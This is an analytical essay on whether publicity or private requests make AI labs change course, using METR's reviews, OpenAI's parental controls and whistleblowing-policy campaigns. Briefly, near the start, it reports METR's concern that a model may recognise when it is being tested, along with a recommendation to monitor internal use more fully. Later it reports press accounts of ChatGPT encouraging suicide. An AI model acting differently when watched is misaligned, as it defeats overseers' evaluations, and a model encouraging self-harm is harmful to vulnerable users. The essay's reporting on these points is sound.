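METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report followed a similar course in early 2026. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February, and by 3 March Anthropic had revised its report. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had concentrated on a single stage of training as the likely source of dangerous goals, when such goals could plausibly arise at other stages. Most of the objections METR removed concerned how Anthropic had argued its case, and better wording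 or a fuller explanation could settle them. METR kept its main objection, that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which would make good behaviour in the tests less reassuring. It also kept its recommendation that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its internal use of Claude Code, a coding tool, instead of 10%.

A third review, in May 2026, dealt with whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had relied largely on a survey of 16 staff and had written that none of them believed the model met the relevant threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR dropped this issue from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, but it kept its more serious complaints about the survey. One was that the lowest probability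 staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which could mean anything from no chance to almost even odds.

Outsiders can see these changes because METR published its reviews from before and after the revisions, with dates and a list of the issues it had removed. Someone who read only Anthropic's final report would see a well-argued paragraph without knowing that a reviewer had asked for it. Anthropic had agreed in advance to an external review that METR could discuss in public, and it knew that any objections it left unanswered would probably be published. An employee who raises a concern with her manager normally has no such arrangement, so success in these reviews is weak evidence about her chances of getting a change made.

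### Checking for unseen successes

This argument can sound like an excuse, because a lab that had ignored every private request could still claim that it had granted some in secret, and nobody outside could disprove it.

But the claim that private successes are common and rarely surface can be tested. If it is true, a lab's complete internal records should contain many granted requests that never reached the press. Those records could be a full log or everything a court orders the lab to hand over on some subject. A few leaked documents would not be enough, because leakers tend to choose the ones that make the lab look worst. The claim would be wrong if complete records contained almost nothing but refusals. Success rates should also be higher where people record requests before knowing the outcomes, and other fields have such records.

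METR's advice to OpenAI on gpt-oss-120b offers a small check, because METR counted the recommendations that OpenAI rejected as well as those it adopted. OpenAI adopted 47% of them, including nearly all of the urgent ones but only three of the other 11. OpenAI had asked only for quick changes, so the difference probably isn't just a matter of effort. Either OpenAI paid attention to what METR thought most important, or the two already agreed about it. The 47% rate is well above the 9% in the invented example, but it comes from one review that the lab had asked for.

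Many private exchanges also seem to remain out of sight. Beaumont reports that UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, and the institute says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies, a tester at the institute, describes what companies do when it shares its findings: "They try to fix it, report something back to us". OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts describe only a few of these exchanges. The rest may include many successes, but Davies says only that companies try to fix the problems, and these are the kind that labs generally want to solve.

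A critic who says that labs seldom act on private requests needs evidence, and so does a lab that says it usually listens. The missing cases weaken the critic's evidence, but they don't support the lab's claim. Someone who knows only the public cases should admit to not knowing how often labs act on private requests.

The lab can find out more easily because it has the records. It could publish how many concerns it received and what it did about them without naming anyone. Koch has called for labs to publish such statistics about their internal whistleblowing channels, and OpenAI had not committed to doing so when Transformer wrote about the idea. A lab may have decent reasons to refuse, such as protecting the people who complained. But if it won't publish even the totals, it shouldn't expect outsiders to give it credit for successes they can't see.

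## The case that labs would have changed anyway

People inside a lab may have been working on a problem for months before a newspaper reports it. Labs also make changes to follow their product roadmaps and to meet the fixed dates when laws take effect. A rival's new safety feature can lead a lab to copy it. An accident usually leads to an internal review whether or not a reporter hears about it, so the accident may prompt both the news story and the fix. Because outsiders see the story first, they credit it with the change.

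Critics may also tend to ask for changes that are already coming. An employee who leaks a concern may have learned of it in the same meetings where colleagues were discussing a fix. Campaigners need victories to show their supporters, so they have a reason to choose demands that the lab seems close to granting. Two online comments make reasonable guesses that labs would have acted without outside pressure. A commenter on the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* doubts that the AI safety movement made much difference to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, because companies had a market incentive to do the research themselves. A comment on *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* suggests that Anthropic's staff were probably "already thinking of considerations like this".

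### "Already underway"

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that stories about ChatGPT encouraging suicide or failing to intervene had been accumulating. OpenAI wrote that week that it would "soon" introduce parental controls. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised the controls within a month and said that the company's work in this area had "already been underway". OpenAI released them on 29 September.

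OpenAI's statement is plausible. The controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if trained reviewers see signs of acute distress. Building all of that in five weeks would be hard, so some of the work probably began before the lawsuit. But OpenAI described the work it had begun "earlier this year" as building "more ways for families to use ChatGPT together", which may not have included the alerts. The press had also been reporting on users in distress for months, so work that began before the lawsuit could still have been a response to publicity.

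The statement is also convenient for the company, because it reassures customers that the company was paying attention and gives critics less reason to think that going to the press works. It carries some risk, since a company that says it already knew about a problem may have to explain in court why it hadn't fixed it. But outsiders usually can't check the claim, and at a large lab somebody has nearly always started something related. OpenAI has made similar claims in other disputes. In one, it said it had caught the problem a month earlier, and in another, it said a change dated from several months before.

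When a lab says it was already fixing a problem, outsiders should change their minds only slightly. Suppose labs with a real plan say this 90% of the time, and labs without one say it 60% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the lab had a plan should raise that to 60% after hearing the statement.

### The probability of necessity

How much credit publicity deserves depends on how likely the change was without it. The probability of necessity puts a number on this, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how to calculate it. Let p1 be the chance of the change by a given date with publicity, and p0 the chance without it. Under two assumptions,

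probability of necessity = (p1 − p0) ÷ p1

Suppose p1 is 0.8 and p0 is 0.3. Out of 100 similar disputes, the lab would make the change in 80 if all of them became public and in 30 if none did. If publicity never stops a change, those 30 are all among the 80, and the lab would change in the other 50 only if they became public. So when a lab has changed after publicity, the chance that the publicity was necessary is 50 in 80, or 0.625.

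For the answer to exceed one half, publicity must have more than doubled the chance of the change. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a similar test from litigation over breast implants, in which a US federal court required a doubling of the risk to prove that the implants had caused a particular plaintiff's illness. Critics would find this test very hard to pass when the change was likely anyway, and no publicity can pass it once p0 reaches 0.5, because p1 can't be more than 1.

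The formula assumes no confounding, which is doubtful here because people don't choose at random which disputes to publicise. If people go to the press mainly after learning that the lab doesn't intend to change, p0 in their cases might be 0.2 instead of 0.3, and the probability of necessity would rise to 0.75. If reporters mostly hear about disputes at labs that are already wavering, p0 might be 0.5, and the probability of necessity would fall to 0.375.

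Tian and Pearl give an invented example of how badly an average can mislead. In a randomised trial, a drug raises deaths from 14 to 16 per 1,000 patients, so it seems to cause only one in eight deaths among those who take it. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, two in 1,000 users die, compared with 28 in 1,000 non-users. Together, the figures show that every user who died outside the trial would have lived without the drug, because the terminally ill patients all avoided it. Publicity might similarly do little for the average request but decide the outcome for the people who choose to use it.

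Looking only at famous concessions makes it even harder to tell whether labs would have changed anyway. *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling* (2026) gives a method for estimating the probability of necessity when researchers have selected their cases by outcome. The method works only if a case's chance of being included depends on the outcome alone. A list of known changes at AI labs doesn't meet this condition, because many of them became known through publicity.

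The other assumption is that publicity never prevents a change, but sometimes it does. An executive who was about to give way may refuse once the story is out, because she doesn't want to encourage more leaks. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption the formula gives only the lowest possible value. The highest is the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0, divided by p1. With the same chances of 0.8 and 0.3, the probability of necessity lies between 0.625 and 0.875.

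Publicity could look more necessary if it sometimes backfires. When all 100 disputes become public, the lab still refuses in 20. At worst, it would have conceded in all 20 without publicity. Only ten of the 30 quiet concessions would then be among the 80 public successes, so the other 70 successes needed publicity. A critic can claim all 70 only by accepting that publicity ruined 20 requests that would otherwise have succeeded.

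### Changing the date

The answer also depends heavily on the deadline, as it did for OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o. The table keeps p1 at 0.8, on the assumption that publicity works within a week or not at all, and increases p0 as the lab has more time to act on its own.

| Deadline | Chance of change without publicity | Probability of necessity if publicity never prevents a change | Highest possible value if it sometimes does |
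|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.02 | 0.975 | 1 |
| Three months | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| One year | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Publicity can make a lab change sooner even if the lab would have changed anyway. A critic who says that a story forced the change and a lab that says the change was already coming could therefore both be right, because the change might not have happened that week without the story but would still have happened that year. People who ask only whether the lab "would have done it anyway" tend to miss this acceleration.

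Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diseases. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine former soldiers exposed to radiation, which brings on leukaemia five years early in everyone who was going to get it. Within 20 years, 24 of them get leukaemia, six in the last five years. Without the radiation, those six would have got it after the 20-year mark, and the other 18 would still have got it before. Counting only the cases that radiation added within the 20 years attributes a quarter of the 24 to radiation, even though it hastened all of them. If the outcome is inevitable, the share added eventually falls to zero as the deadline moves later. For example, everyone born in 1860 who caught rabies would have been dead 120 years after infection anyway, even though rabies was what killed them.

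Asking how many days publicity saved is therefore often more useful than asking whether it was necessary. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) points out that turning a measured quantity into a yes-or-no outcome discards information. But nobody can observe the same dispute both with and without publicity. An experiment that randomly chose which complaints to publicise could estimate the average number of days saved, but not the number for any particular complaint.

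Labs occasionally admit that outside events made them act sooner. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published in the week of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but decided to "share more now" because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. This is good evidence that outside events brought the announcement forward, although it doesn't show when the parental controls would have arrived without them. If they would have arrived the following March, the earlier date gave families six more months of protection, which is a real gain even if OpenAI would have introduced the controls anyway.

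### Several causes at once

Publicity rarely acts alone, and other causes make its effect harder to calculate. One possibility is pre-emption, in which one cause produces a change that a second cause would soon have produced anyway. Suppose a lab's board plans to abolish a contract term on Friday and has the votes to do it. On Wednesday a newspaper prints the term, and the chief executive drops it that afternoon. The story caused the change, but the term would have been gone by Saturday without it. In a wartime example from Greenland and Robins, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet is plainly the cause of death, although without it he might have lived only ten seconds longer.

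Joint causes are different because neither would be enough alone. A safety team may have written a memo explaining how to fix a flaw, and executives may have declined to pay for the fix. A news story then makes them willing to pay, but without the memo nobody would know how to fix the flaw. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe diseases this way, as the result of several component causes that are sufficient together but would not be if any one were missing.

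In a case of overdetermination, either of two causes would have been enough. For example, a regulator's order and a newspaper article might reach a lab's chief executive on the same morning. If she would have acted on either, removing only one of them would not have prevented the change. The philosopher David Lewis thought that people have no clear judgements about what caused what in such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

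Outsiders often can't tell which of these they are looking at. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company worked closely with advocacy groups, including Common Sense Media, and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI also faced the lawsuit and the press coverage, and it may already have built some of the controls. The attorneys general might have got the controls without any press coverage, or OpenAI might have listened to them because of it.

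Adding up shares of credit is therefore a mistake. If a change required both the safety team and the newspaper, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without them, so their claims add up to 200%. If either would have been enough alone (overdetermination), neither can say so, and the claims add up to zero. A funder who totals the victories that different groups report could count the same concession several times, or miss one that two groups would each have won alone.

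*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends a method from game theory that avoids this. It averages how much each cause adds across every order in which the causes could have arrived. Suppose the chance of a change is zero with no pressure, 0.2 with private objections alone, 0.4 with publicity alone and 0.9 with both. Publicity adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.55. Private objections add 0.2 or 0.5, which averages 0.35. The two values add up to 0.9, the chance of a change with both causes present. Crediting each cause with the drop in that chance when it alone is removed would give publicity 0.7 and private objections 0.5, a total of 1.2.

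Shapley values have drawbacks here. They ignore which cause came first, so in the contract-term example they give half the credit to a board vote that never took place. Sempere expects ignoring order to be the method's most controversial feature. The results also depend on how one counts the participants. If a memo and a news story were both necessary, each gets half the credit. If one counts the newspaper and the campaigner who tipped it off as separate necessary causes, publicity's combined share rises to two thirds, even though nothing changed at the lab.

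Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes another measure of responsibility, based on how close each person came to being decisive. For example, a lab might delay any launch that at least six senior researchers object to. If exactly six object, each is fully responsible for the delay. If 11 object, five would have to change their minds before any of the others became decisive, so each of the 11 has a responsibility of one sixth. This fits the sense that each objector matters less when there are more of them, but the shares don't add up to one in either case.

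Shapley values seem better suited to dividing credit afterwards than to deciding what to do next. An employee whose private objections are already on record needs to know what going to the press would add, which in the example is 0.7. Sempere would probably disagree, because he shows that two donors who each maximise the difference they personally make can end up funding a joint project worth 15 units of benefit instead of two separate ones worth 20.

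### How much a plan is worth

Defenders of publicity can fairly reply that companies often drop, shrink or postpone their plans. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let artists and other creators keep their work out of its training data. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* that the tool was due by 2025. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025), that deadline passed without a release, and OpenAI had stopped mentioning the tool. If a newspaper campaign had forced OpenAI to release an opt-out tool in December 2024, OpenAI could have pointed to its May announcement and said the tool was coming anyway, and most people would have believed it.

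Companies in other industries also fail to follow through on their plans. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets to cut their carbon emissions by 2020 and found that 88 failed and 320 had targets that disappeared. Finnair's target, for example, was missing from its financial statements when 2020 came, and the airline had set two new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). A company can abandon a target and still cut its emissions, so the figures don't show that nearly 40% of the companies did nothing. But an item on an internal roadmap is probably easier to drop than these formal targets with end dates, and nobody outside will notice.

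OpenAI's response to the lawsuit included two features that took very different amounts of time to arrive. In August 2025 the company said it was considering a feature that would let ChatGPT contact someone the user had chosen in advance. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) said the feature was coming "soon". The rollout began on 7 May, according to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), more than eight months after OpenAI first raised the idea. OpenAI had set a deadline for the parental controls, and it released them 27 days after making that promise. They may have been closer to completion. Even so, a company could describe both features as work in progress, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from that description about when either would arrive.

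A dated decision is better evidence than an intention, especially if it names someone to carry it out and provides the staff to do so. Media Manager shows that a date isn't enough. The decision also has to predate the publicity and be for the same change. A lab's plan to rewrite one clause of a contract doesn't show that it planned to abolish the contract.

These conditions lower p0 quickly. Suppose a planned change has a 70% chance of surviving budget cuts and changes of mind, and a 60% chance of arriving within the year if it survives. The chance of getting it within the year without publicity is then 42%. If there is only a 50% chance that it would have been as broad as the change the critics won, p0 for that broad change falls to 21%. With p1 still at 0.8, the probability that publicity was necessary for the broad change is about 0.74. Publicity can therefore have been necessary for most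 of what the critics got even if the lab had a real plan.

### The cost to later requests

Publicity can also make future requests less likely to succeed. After a leak, a lab may restrict who can read internal discussions or stop showing drafts to outside reviewers. The formula omits this effect because it covers one change at a time. If publicity raises the chance of one concession from 0.3 to 0.8 but makes each of ten later requests of similar importance five percentage points less likely to succeed, the expected loss cancels the gain.

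A public campaign may also push a lab to make the wrong change. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Johnston worries that companies may end up doing more "to look better, rather than doing more to be better". A lab might take engineers off a dull but useful safeguard to build one that will satisfy reporters. The campaign would then have caused the change, but users would be slightly worse off.

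## The case that private requests work because publicity is possible

A lab may grant a private request because the person making it could go to the press if the lab refused. In that case, private pressure works partly because publicity is possible, and that possibility deserves some of the credit for changes the press never heard about.

Scholars call this kind of bargaining private politics, because the activist tries to change a company directly instead of asking a legislature or a court to do it. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) traces an activist's influence to the possibility that the public will support the cause. It's enough for the company to imagine public anger that doesn't exist yet. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (Abito, Besanko and Diermeier, 2014) models an activist whose attacks on a company's reputation lead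 it to regulate itself. In the paper's main example of a campaign that benefits society, the company cares a great deal about its reputation, the harm at stake is serious and the activist isn't too passionate.

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) describes how the animal rights group PETA uses the possibility of publicity in private negotiations. PETA buys shares in fast-food companies so that it can threaten them with a shareholder resolution during the talks. In 2009, after nine years of working with McDonald's on animal welfare, it ended the truce because of a dispute over how to slaughter chickens and launched a public campaign called "McCruelty". Most people who remember the dispute probably know about the campaign but not the nine years of talks.

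### What it costs to refuse

In the theory's simplest form, a lab grants a private request when the loss from making the change is smaller than the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss from exposure. Suppose a refused request has a 0.3 chance of becoming public, and publicity would cause a loss of 10 units in staff, customers and executives' time. The expected loss from refusing is 3 units, so the lab quietly makes a change that would lose it 2 units and refuses one that would lose it 5.

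For the threat of publicity to work, the lab must believe that giving in will make exposure less likely. If an angry former employee might tell the story anyway, granting the request may only reduce the chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.2. The lab then gains just 1 by giving in, so it refuses both changes. Campaigners who attack companies for partial progress create the same problem. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston gives the example of Mercy for Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a commitment on chicken welfare. He doubts that anyone at the charity thought Popeyes had done enough, but by praising it, the charity showed other companies that they would get something for improving.

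A slightly fuller version of the rule also explains why a lab might refuse a request in private and grant it days after a news story, even if nobody there has changed their mind about its merits. Suppose the lab loses 5 if it makes the change, 10 as soon as a story exposes its refusal, and another 6 if it then keeps refusing. Before the story appears, there is a 0.3 chance that refusing will lose the lab 10 and then another 5 when it makes the change anyway. That is an expected loss of 4.5, slightly less than the 5 it would lose by agreeing. Once the story is out, the lab has lost the 10 whatever it does, so it makes the change and loses another 5 rather than another 6.

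Suppose people make 100 private requests, 40 for changes that cost 2 and 60 for changes that cost 5. The lab cares only about these costs. The table shows what happens as the chance of exposure rises.

| Chance that a refused request becomes public | Granted in private | Granted after publicity | Never granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 18 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

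This lab would grant nothing if publicity were impossible. If a refused request has a 0.1 chance of becoming public, even a complete log would show every private request failing and every public one succeeding, so critics would seem to be right that only publicity works. If the chance is 0.6, the log would contain no public cases, and a manager could use it to argue that publicity is unnecessary. If the chance is 0.3, the possibility of publicity accounts for all 58 changes, although only 18 reach the press.

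On this view, public campaigns happen when private bargaining has failed. Comparing the success rates of private requests and public campaigns therefore doesn't measure what publicity contributes, because the possibility of publicity affects both.

Some experimental evidence suggests that threats raise private offers, but it is fairly thin. Baron and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people played the managers of two companies whose technology threatened internet users' privacy. A cooperative activist would endorse one company and shield it from attack, while a confrontational activist would attack the other. The more harm the confrontational activist threatened, the more the companies offered the cooperative one. The company that already had a basic privacy policy offered less than its rival, and the activists favoured it anyway. But the rules forced the company under attack to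 make concessions equal to the threatened harm, so the experiment couldn't show whether real companies give in. Baron and colleagues also say they designed it to measure particular behaviours, such as favouritism, not to test their theory.

### The campaign for published whistleblowing policies

The closest AI example is a campaign to make labs publish their whistleblowing policies, which explain how employees can report problems and how they will be protected. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the German group Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), which hosts AIWI, noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs.

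AIWI launched its public campaign that month. Its announcement, *AI Companies*, lists more than 30 supporters, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted labs to publish their complete policies, including whom they protect and how they investigate reports. AIWI also urged labs to publish figures on how well their reporting systems worked.

AIWI pressured labs by publishing a table in which only OpenAI met the basic standard, but it also promised to work with and commend companies that became more open. Meanwhile, it was lobbying in private. One company responded with the cease-and-desist letter that Koch described to Transformer. AIWI had been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, which may have annoyed executives more than the table did. Koch said that AIWI had prepared for a reaction like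 this and was comfortable with its legal position. He withheld the company's name, so he could still reveal it if private talks failed. The company was still unnamed when The Information mentioned the letter in 2026.

In late September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the law protects employees who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response, and took effect on 1 January 2026. Labs must give these employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, update them monthly on any investigation, and remind them of their rights every year. These rules don't require a lab to publish its policy. But a lab that already has to set up such a system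 and explain it to staff loses little by posting the policy on its website, so the law probably made AIWI's request easier to grant.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Its policies on other misconduct remained private. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company as the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. This praise is weak evidence of why Anthropic published, because AIWI had promised to commend labs that did so, and describing the decision as voluntary makes the commendation more generous. SB 53 was also about to take effect. AIWI was unsure of the legal basis for a section of the policy that treated internal reports as legally protected.

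Anthropic had other reasons to publish. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, advised the company to publish its full policy and "match OpenAI's transparency standard". The table lists the possible causes and whether each also applied to the labs that didn't publish.

| Possible cause | Date | Did it reach the other labs? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's example | October 2024 | Yes |
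| The Future of Life Institute's advice and survey questions | From July 2025 | Yes, though not every lab answered |
| AIWI's public campaign | From July 2025 | Yes |
| AIWI's private lobbying | 2025 | AIWI has not named every lab it approached |
| SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Yes, if their models are large enough |
| The EU's code of practice, which gives online publication as an example of good practice | 2025 | Only labs that signed it |
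| Anthropic's public support for SB 53, which would have made secrecy awkward | September 2025 | Probably not |
| An earlier METR review, for which Anthropic had informally described how staff used its reporting system | Before December 2025 | Not as far as is known |
| Requests from Anthropic's own staff, or its leaders' own wishes | Unknown | Unknown |

There is some evidence that Anthropic intended to disclose something before Transformer reported that a policy was coming. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies with private policies why they were private, Anthropic replied that it expected "to share more publicly in the near future". The Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported this reply in November, and Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the full index on 2 December.

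But the reply doesn't show that Anthropic planned to publish before the campaign began. The Future of Life Institute (2025) printed answers from three companies in July, and Anthropic was not one of them, so the first record of its plan dates from after AIWI had started campaigning. Separating these causes would require knowing when Anthropic decided to publish and when AIWI first approached it. If Anthropic decided before July 2025, it might still have been responding to OpenAI's example, but not to the public campaign.

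### Labs that faced the same pressure

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral faced the same campaign, and none had published a full policy by December 2025. They still hadn't by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google counts its public code of conduct as a whistleblowing policy, but the institute doesn't. Meta has a policy that its employees can read but outsiders can't find. Mistral says it has a formal policy, and xAI has described some of its protections in a survey.

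The campaign was therefore not enough to make a lab publish, even combined with SB 53, although Anthropic might not have published without it. The theory can explain why the labs acted differently. Anthropic may have had more to lose by looking secretive, and publishing only part of its policies had few drawbacks. Google and Meta have already been through many whistleblower scandals, so one more complaint may not worry them much. But it is easy to invent explanations like these once we know what each lab did. To really test the theory, somebody would have had to estimate in July 2025 how much each lab stood to lose by publishing and by refusing.

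AIWI's table left out the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, none of which had published a policy by June 2026. By comparison, one of the five labs that AIWI was pressing to publish did so. These numbers are far too small to show that the campaign had an effect, and the Chinese labs work under different laws.

Some labs made concessions without publishing their policies. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that companies had begun to take its index more seriously, and mentioned Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. Google had described the policy in its survey answers. In 2026 the institute scored Google's policy at 5.6 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic's and 5.4 for OpenAI's. But Google's score depended largely on its own description of the policy, which outsiders can't check against the policy itself.

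Meta ignored the survey in 2025 but answered it in 2026. It said it was developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same words, so the law is more likely than the campaign to have caused this change.

OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. AIWI had privately sent the company's leadership a detailed evaluation of the old policy and discussed it with them before publishing it. This is close to what the theory describes, a private request from a group that could easily make its criticisms public. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that OpenAI at least partly addressed three of its five critical recommendations. One of AIWI's complaints was that OpenAI didn't commit to telling whistleblowers anything after they reported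 a problem. OpenAI had said in its 2025 survey answers it had no specific timelines. Under the new policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the evaluation arrived. OpenAI (2026) announced the revision without giving a reason for it. The match between AIWI's advice and the new policy is not strong evidence that AIWI caused the changes, because AIWI based its advice on EU rules and international standards, and a competent lawyer might have found the same gaps independently. SB 53 is another likely cause, since the policy refers to the law and came out 11 days after it took effect. But the policy does not simply copy the law, since AIWI found no explicit promise of several things the law requires, such as monthly updates and an annual notice to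 employees.

The Information suggested that OpenAI's revision could push other labs to follow. None of the remaining four had published a full policy five months later.

### People who cannot go public

If labs grant private requests because they fear publicity, people who can't credibly go public should win less than people who can, at least when the changes they ask for would harm the lab equally. Suppose a lab thinks that, if refused, one in 20 employees would go to the press and 12 in 20 campaign groups would. If exposure would do the lab 10 units of harm, an employee can win changes that would do it up to 0.5 units of harm, and a campaign group can win changes that would do up to 6.

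Alex Turner avoided the press and made no progress at Google DeepMind, which fits this prediction. But Google also resisted public pressure over its Pentagon contract, so he may have failed simply because he was asking for a lot.

Meta seems to fit as well. An arbitration ruling prohibits a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Other employees who saw this would probably be more reluctant to threaten to speak out, and Meta is one of the labs that hasn't published its policy. But a company that dislikes criticism might silence former employees and keep its policies private even if its ability to silence people didn't affect how it responds to their requests.

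Formal permission to speak is also a poor measure of how credible an employee's threat to go public is. The Future of Life Institute gave Google 10 out of 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0 for protecting people who responsibly go to the media after other channels fail. Yet Google's employees probably don't have the most bargaining power of the three. One of its AI engineers has told a UK employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, although Google disputes his account.

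Another problem with comparing different people is that those who can go public tend to be more senior or have an organisation behind them, and a lab might listen to them for those reasons alone. A better test would follow the same people as their threats became more credible. For example, if the possibility of publicity matters, private requests from employees covered by SB 53 should have succeeded more often after January 2026. Colleagues at the same lab whom the law doesn't cover would provide a comparison. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities, not to newspapers, but a report to the authorities could still lead to exposure. A lab that logged its employees' requests could check this fairly easily, but outsiders can't.

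### Arguments without threats

Trusted insiders may also persuade a lab by argument alone. An executive who learns that a safeguard doesn't work may fix it because she wants it to work. Under the rule, the lab benefits from the change itself, so it makes the change even with no chance of exposure. OpenAI's one-day fix of the weaknesses that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent is probably an example. Baron and colleagues allow for this in their theory, because they think cooperative activists get some of their bargaining power from expertise. They mention a World Wildlife Fund programme that works with a single company in each industry.

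No evidence could count against the theory if its defenders explained every private success by the threat of a leak, on the grounds that anybody might leak anything. The theory is more useful as a claim about changes that leave the lab worse off, though arguments can matter there too. Suppose a lab expects a requested change to cause it a loss of 5, and an engineer shows that the loss will be only 2. If refusing carries a 0.3 chance of exposure, and exposure would do damage of 10, the expected damage from refusing is 3. The lab now grants the request, which it would have refused without her argument or without the possibility of publicity.

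Argument may not help when both sides know the facts and still disagree. OpenAI's policy is that ordinary discussion is the best way to raise most AI safety concerns. If an employee escalates one, the company checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It says this is not a formal investigation. The check could help an employee whose managers have missed an important fact, but one who thinks well-informed executives made a reckless decision may have no option left but publicity.

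Threatening to publish can lead a lab to restrict access, however. Suppose an outside adviser learns of 20 problems a year, the costs of fixing them are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the exposure of any one would cost the lab 10. If the lab puts the chance of exposure at 0.1, it fixes the problems that cost less than 1 to fix, or about two of the 20. If the adviser raises that chance to 0.3 by threatening to publish, the lab fixes about six. But if the lab responds by showing her only five problems a year, it fixes about 1.5. The threat gets more problems fixed only if she still sees more than a third of the original 20.

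Groups can avoid this if one makes threats and another gives advice. Sociologists call the benefit to the moderate group the radical flank effect. For example, the office supplier Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor a paper company's promise to preserve forests. Baron and colleagues think that protests at Staples' shops by another group, the Rainforest Action Network, made Greenpeace a more attractive partner.

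Johnston accepts that extreme action can make modest reforms more acceptable, but in the discussion under *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* he doubts that this works when the radicals attack the reform itself. He had campaigned for cage-free eggs, and says activists who called the reform a scam only reinforced the myth that it was meaningless. A group that denounced Anthropic's partial whistleblowing policy as worthless might similarly make Google less willing to publish its own.

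## How often private requests succeed where they were recorded

In some fields outside AI, people who made private requests kept records of them and later opened those records to researchers or the public. If private requests often succeed but the successes rarely become public, these records should contain many successes that the press never reported.

### Letters from shareholders

TIAA-CREF, a pension fund for American university teachers, used to write privately to companies whose shares it owned, asking them to change how they were run. *The Influence of Institutions on Corporate Governance through Private Negotiations* (Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach, 1998) examined the fund's correspondence with 45 companies between 1992 and 1996. One request was for confidential voting, which stops managers from finding out how each shareholder voted. The fund reached an agreement more than 95% of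 the time, and in more than 70% of cases it did so without a shareholder vote. At least 87% of the companies then took steps to comply.

Someone who followed only shareholder votes would have missed about 30 of these agreements, so private successes can be very common and almost invisible. But the sample is small, and the fund chose which companies to approach and what to ask for.

*Active ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) found a much lower success rate, 18%, in another large investor's records of 2,152 engagements with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Each engagement was a series of contacts about an environmental, social or governance concern. The investor used letters, emails, phone calls, conversations with managers and its votes as a shareholder, according to Cambridge Judge Business School (2015). Success took two or three contacts on average and typically came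 a year and a half after the first. The main weakness is that the investor itself decided which engagements had succeeded.

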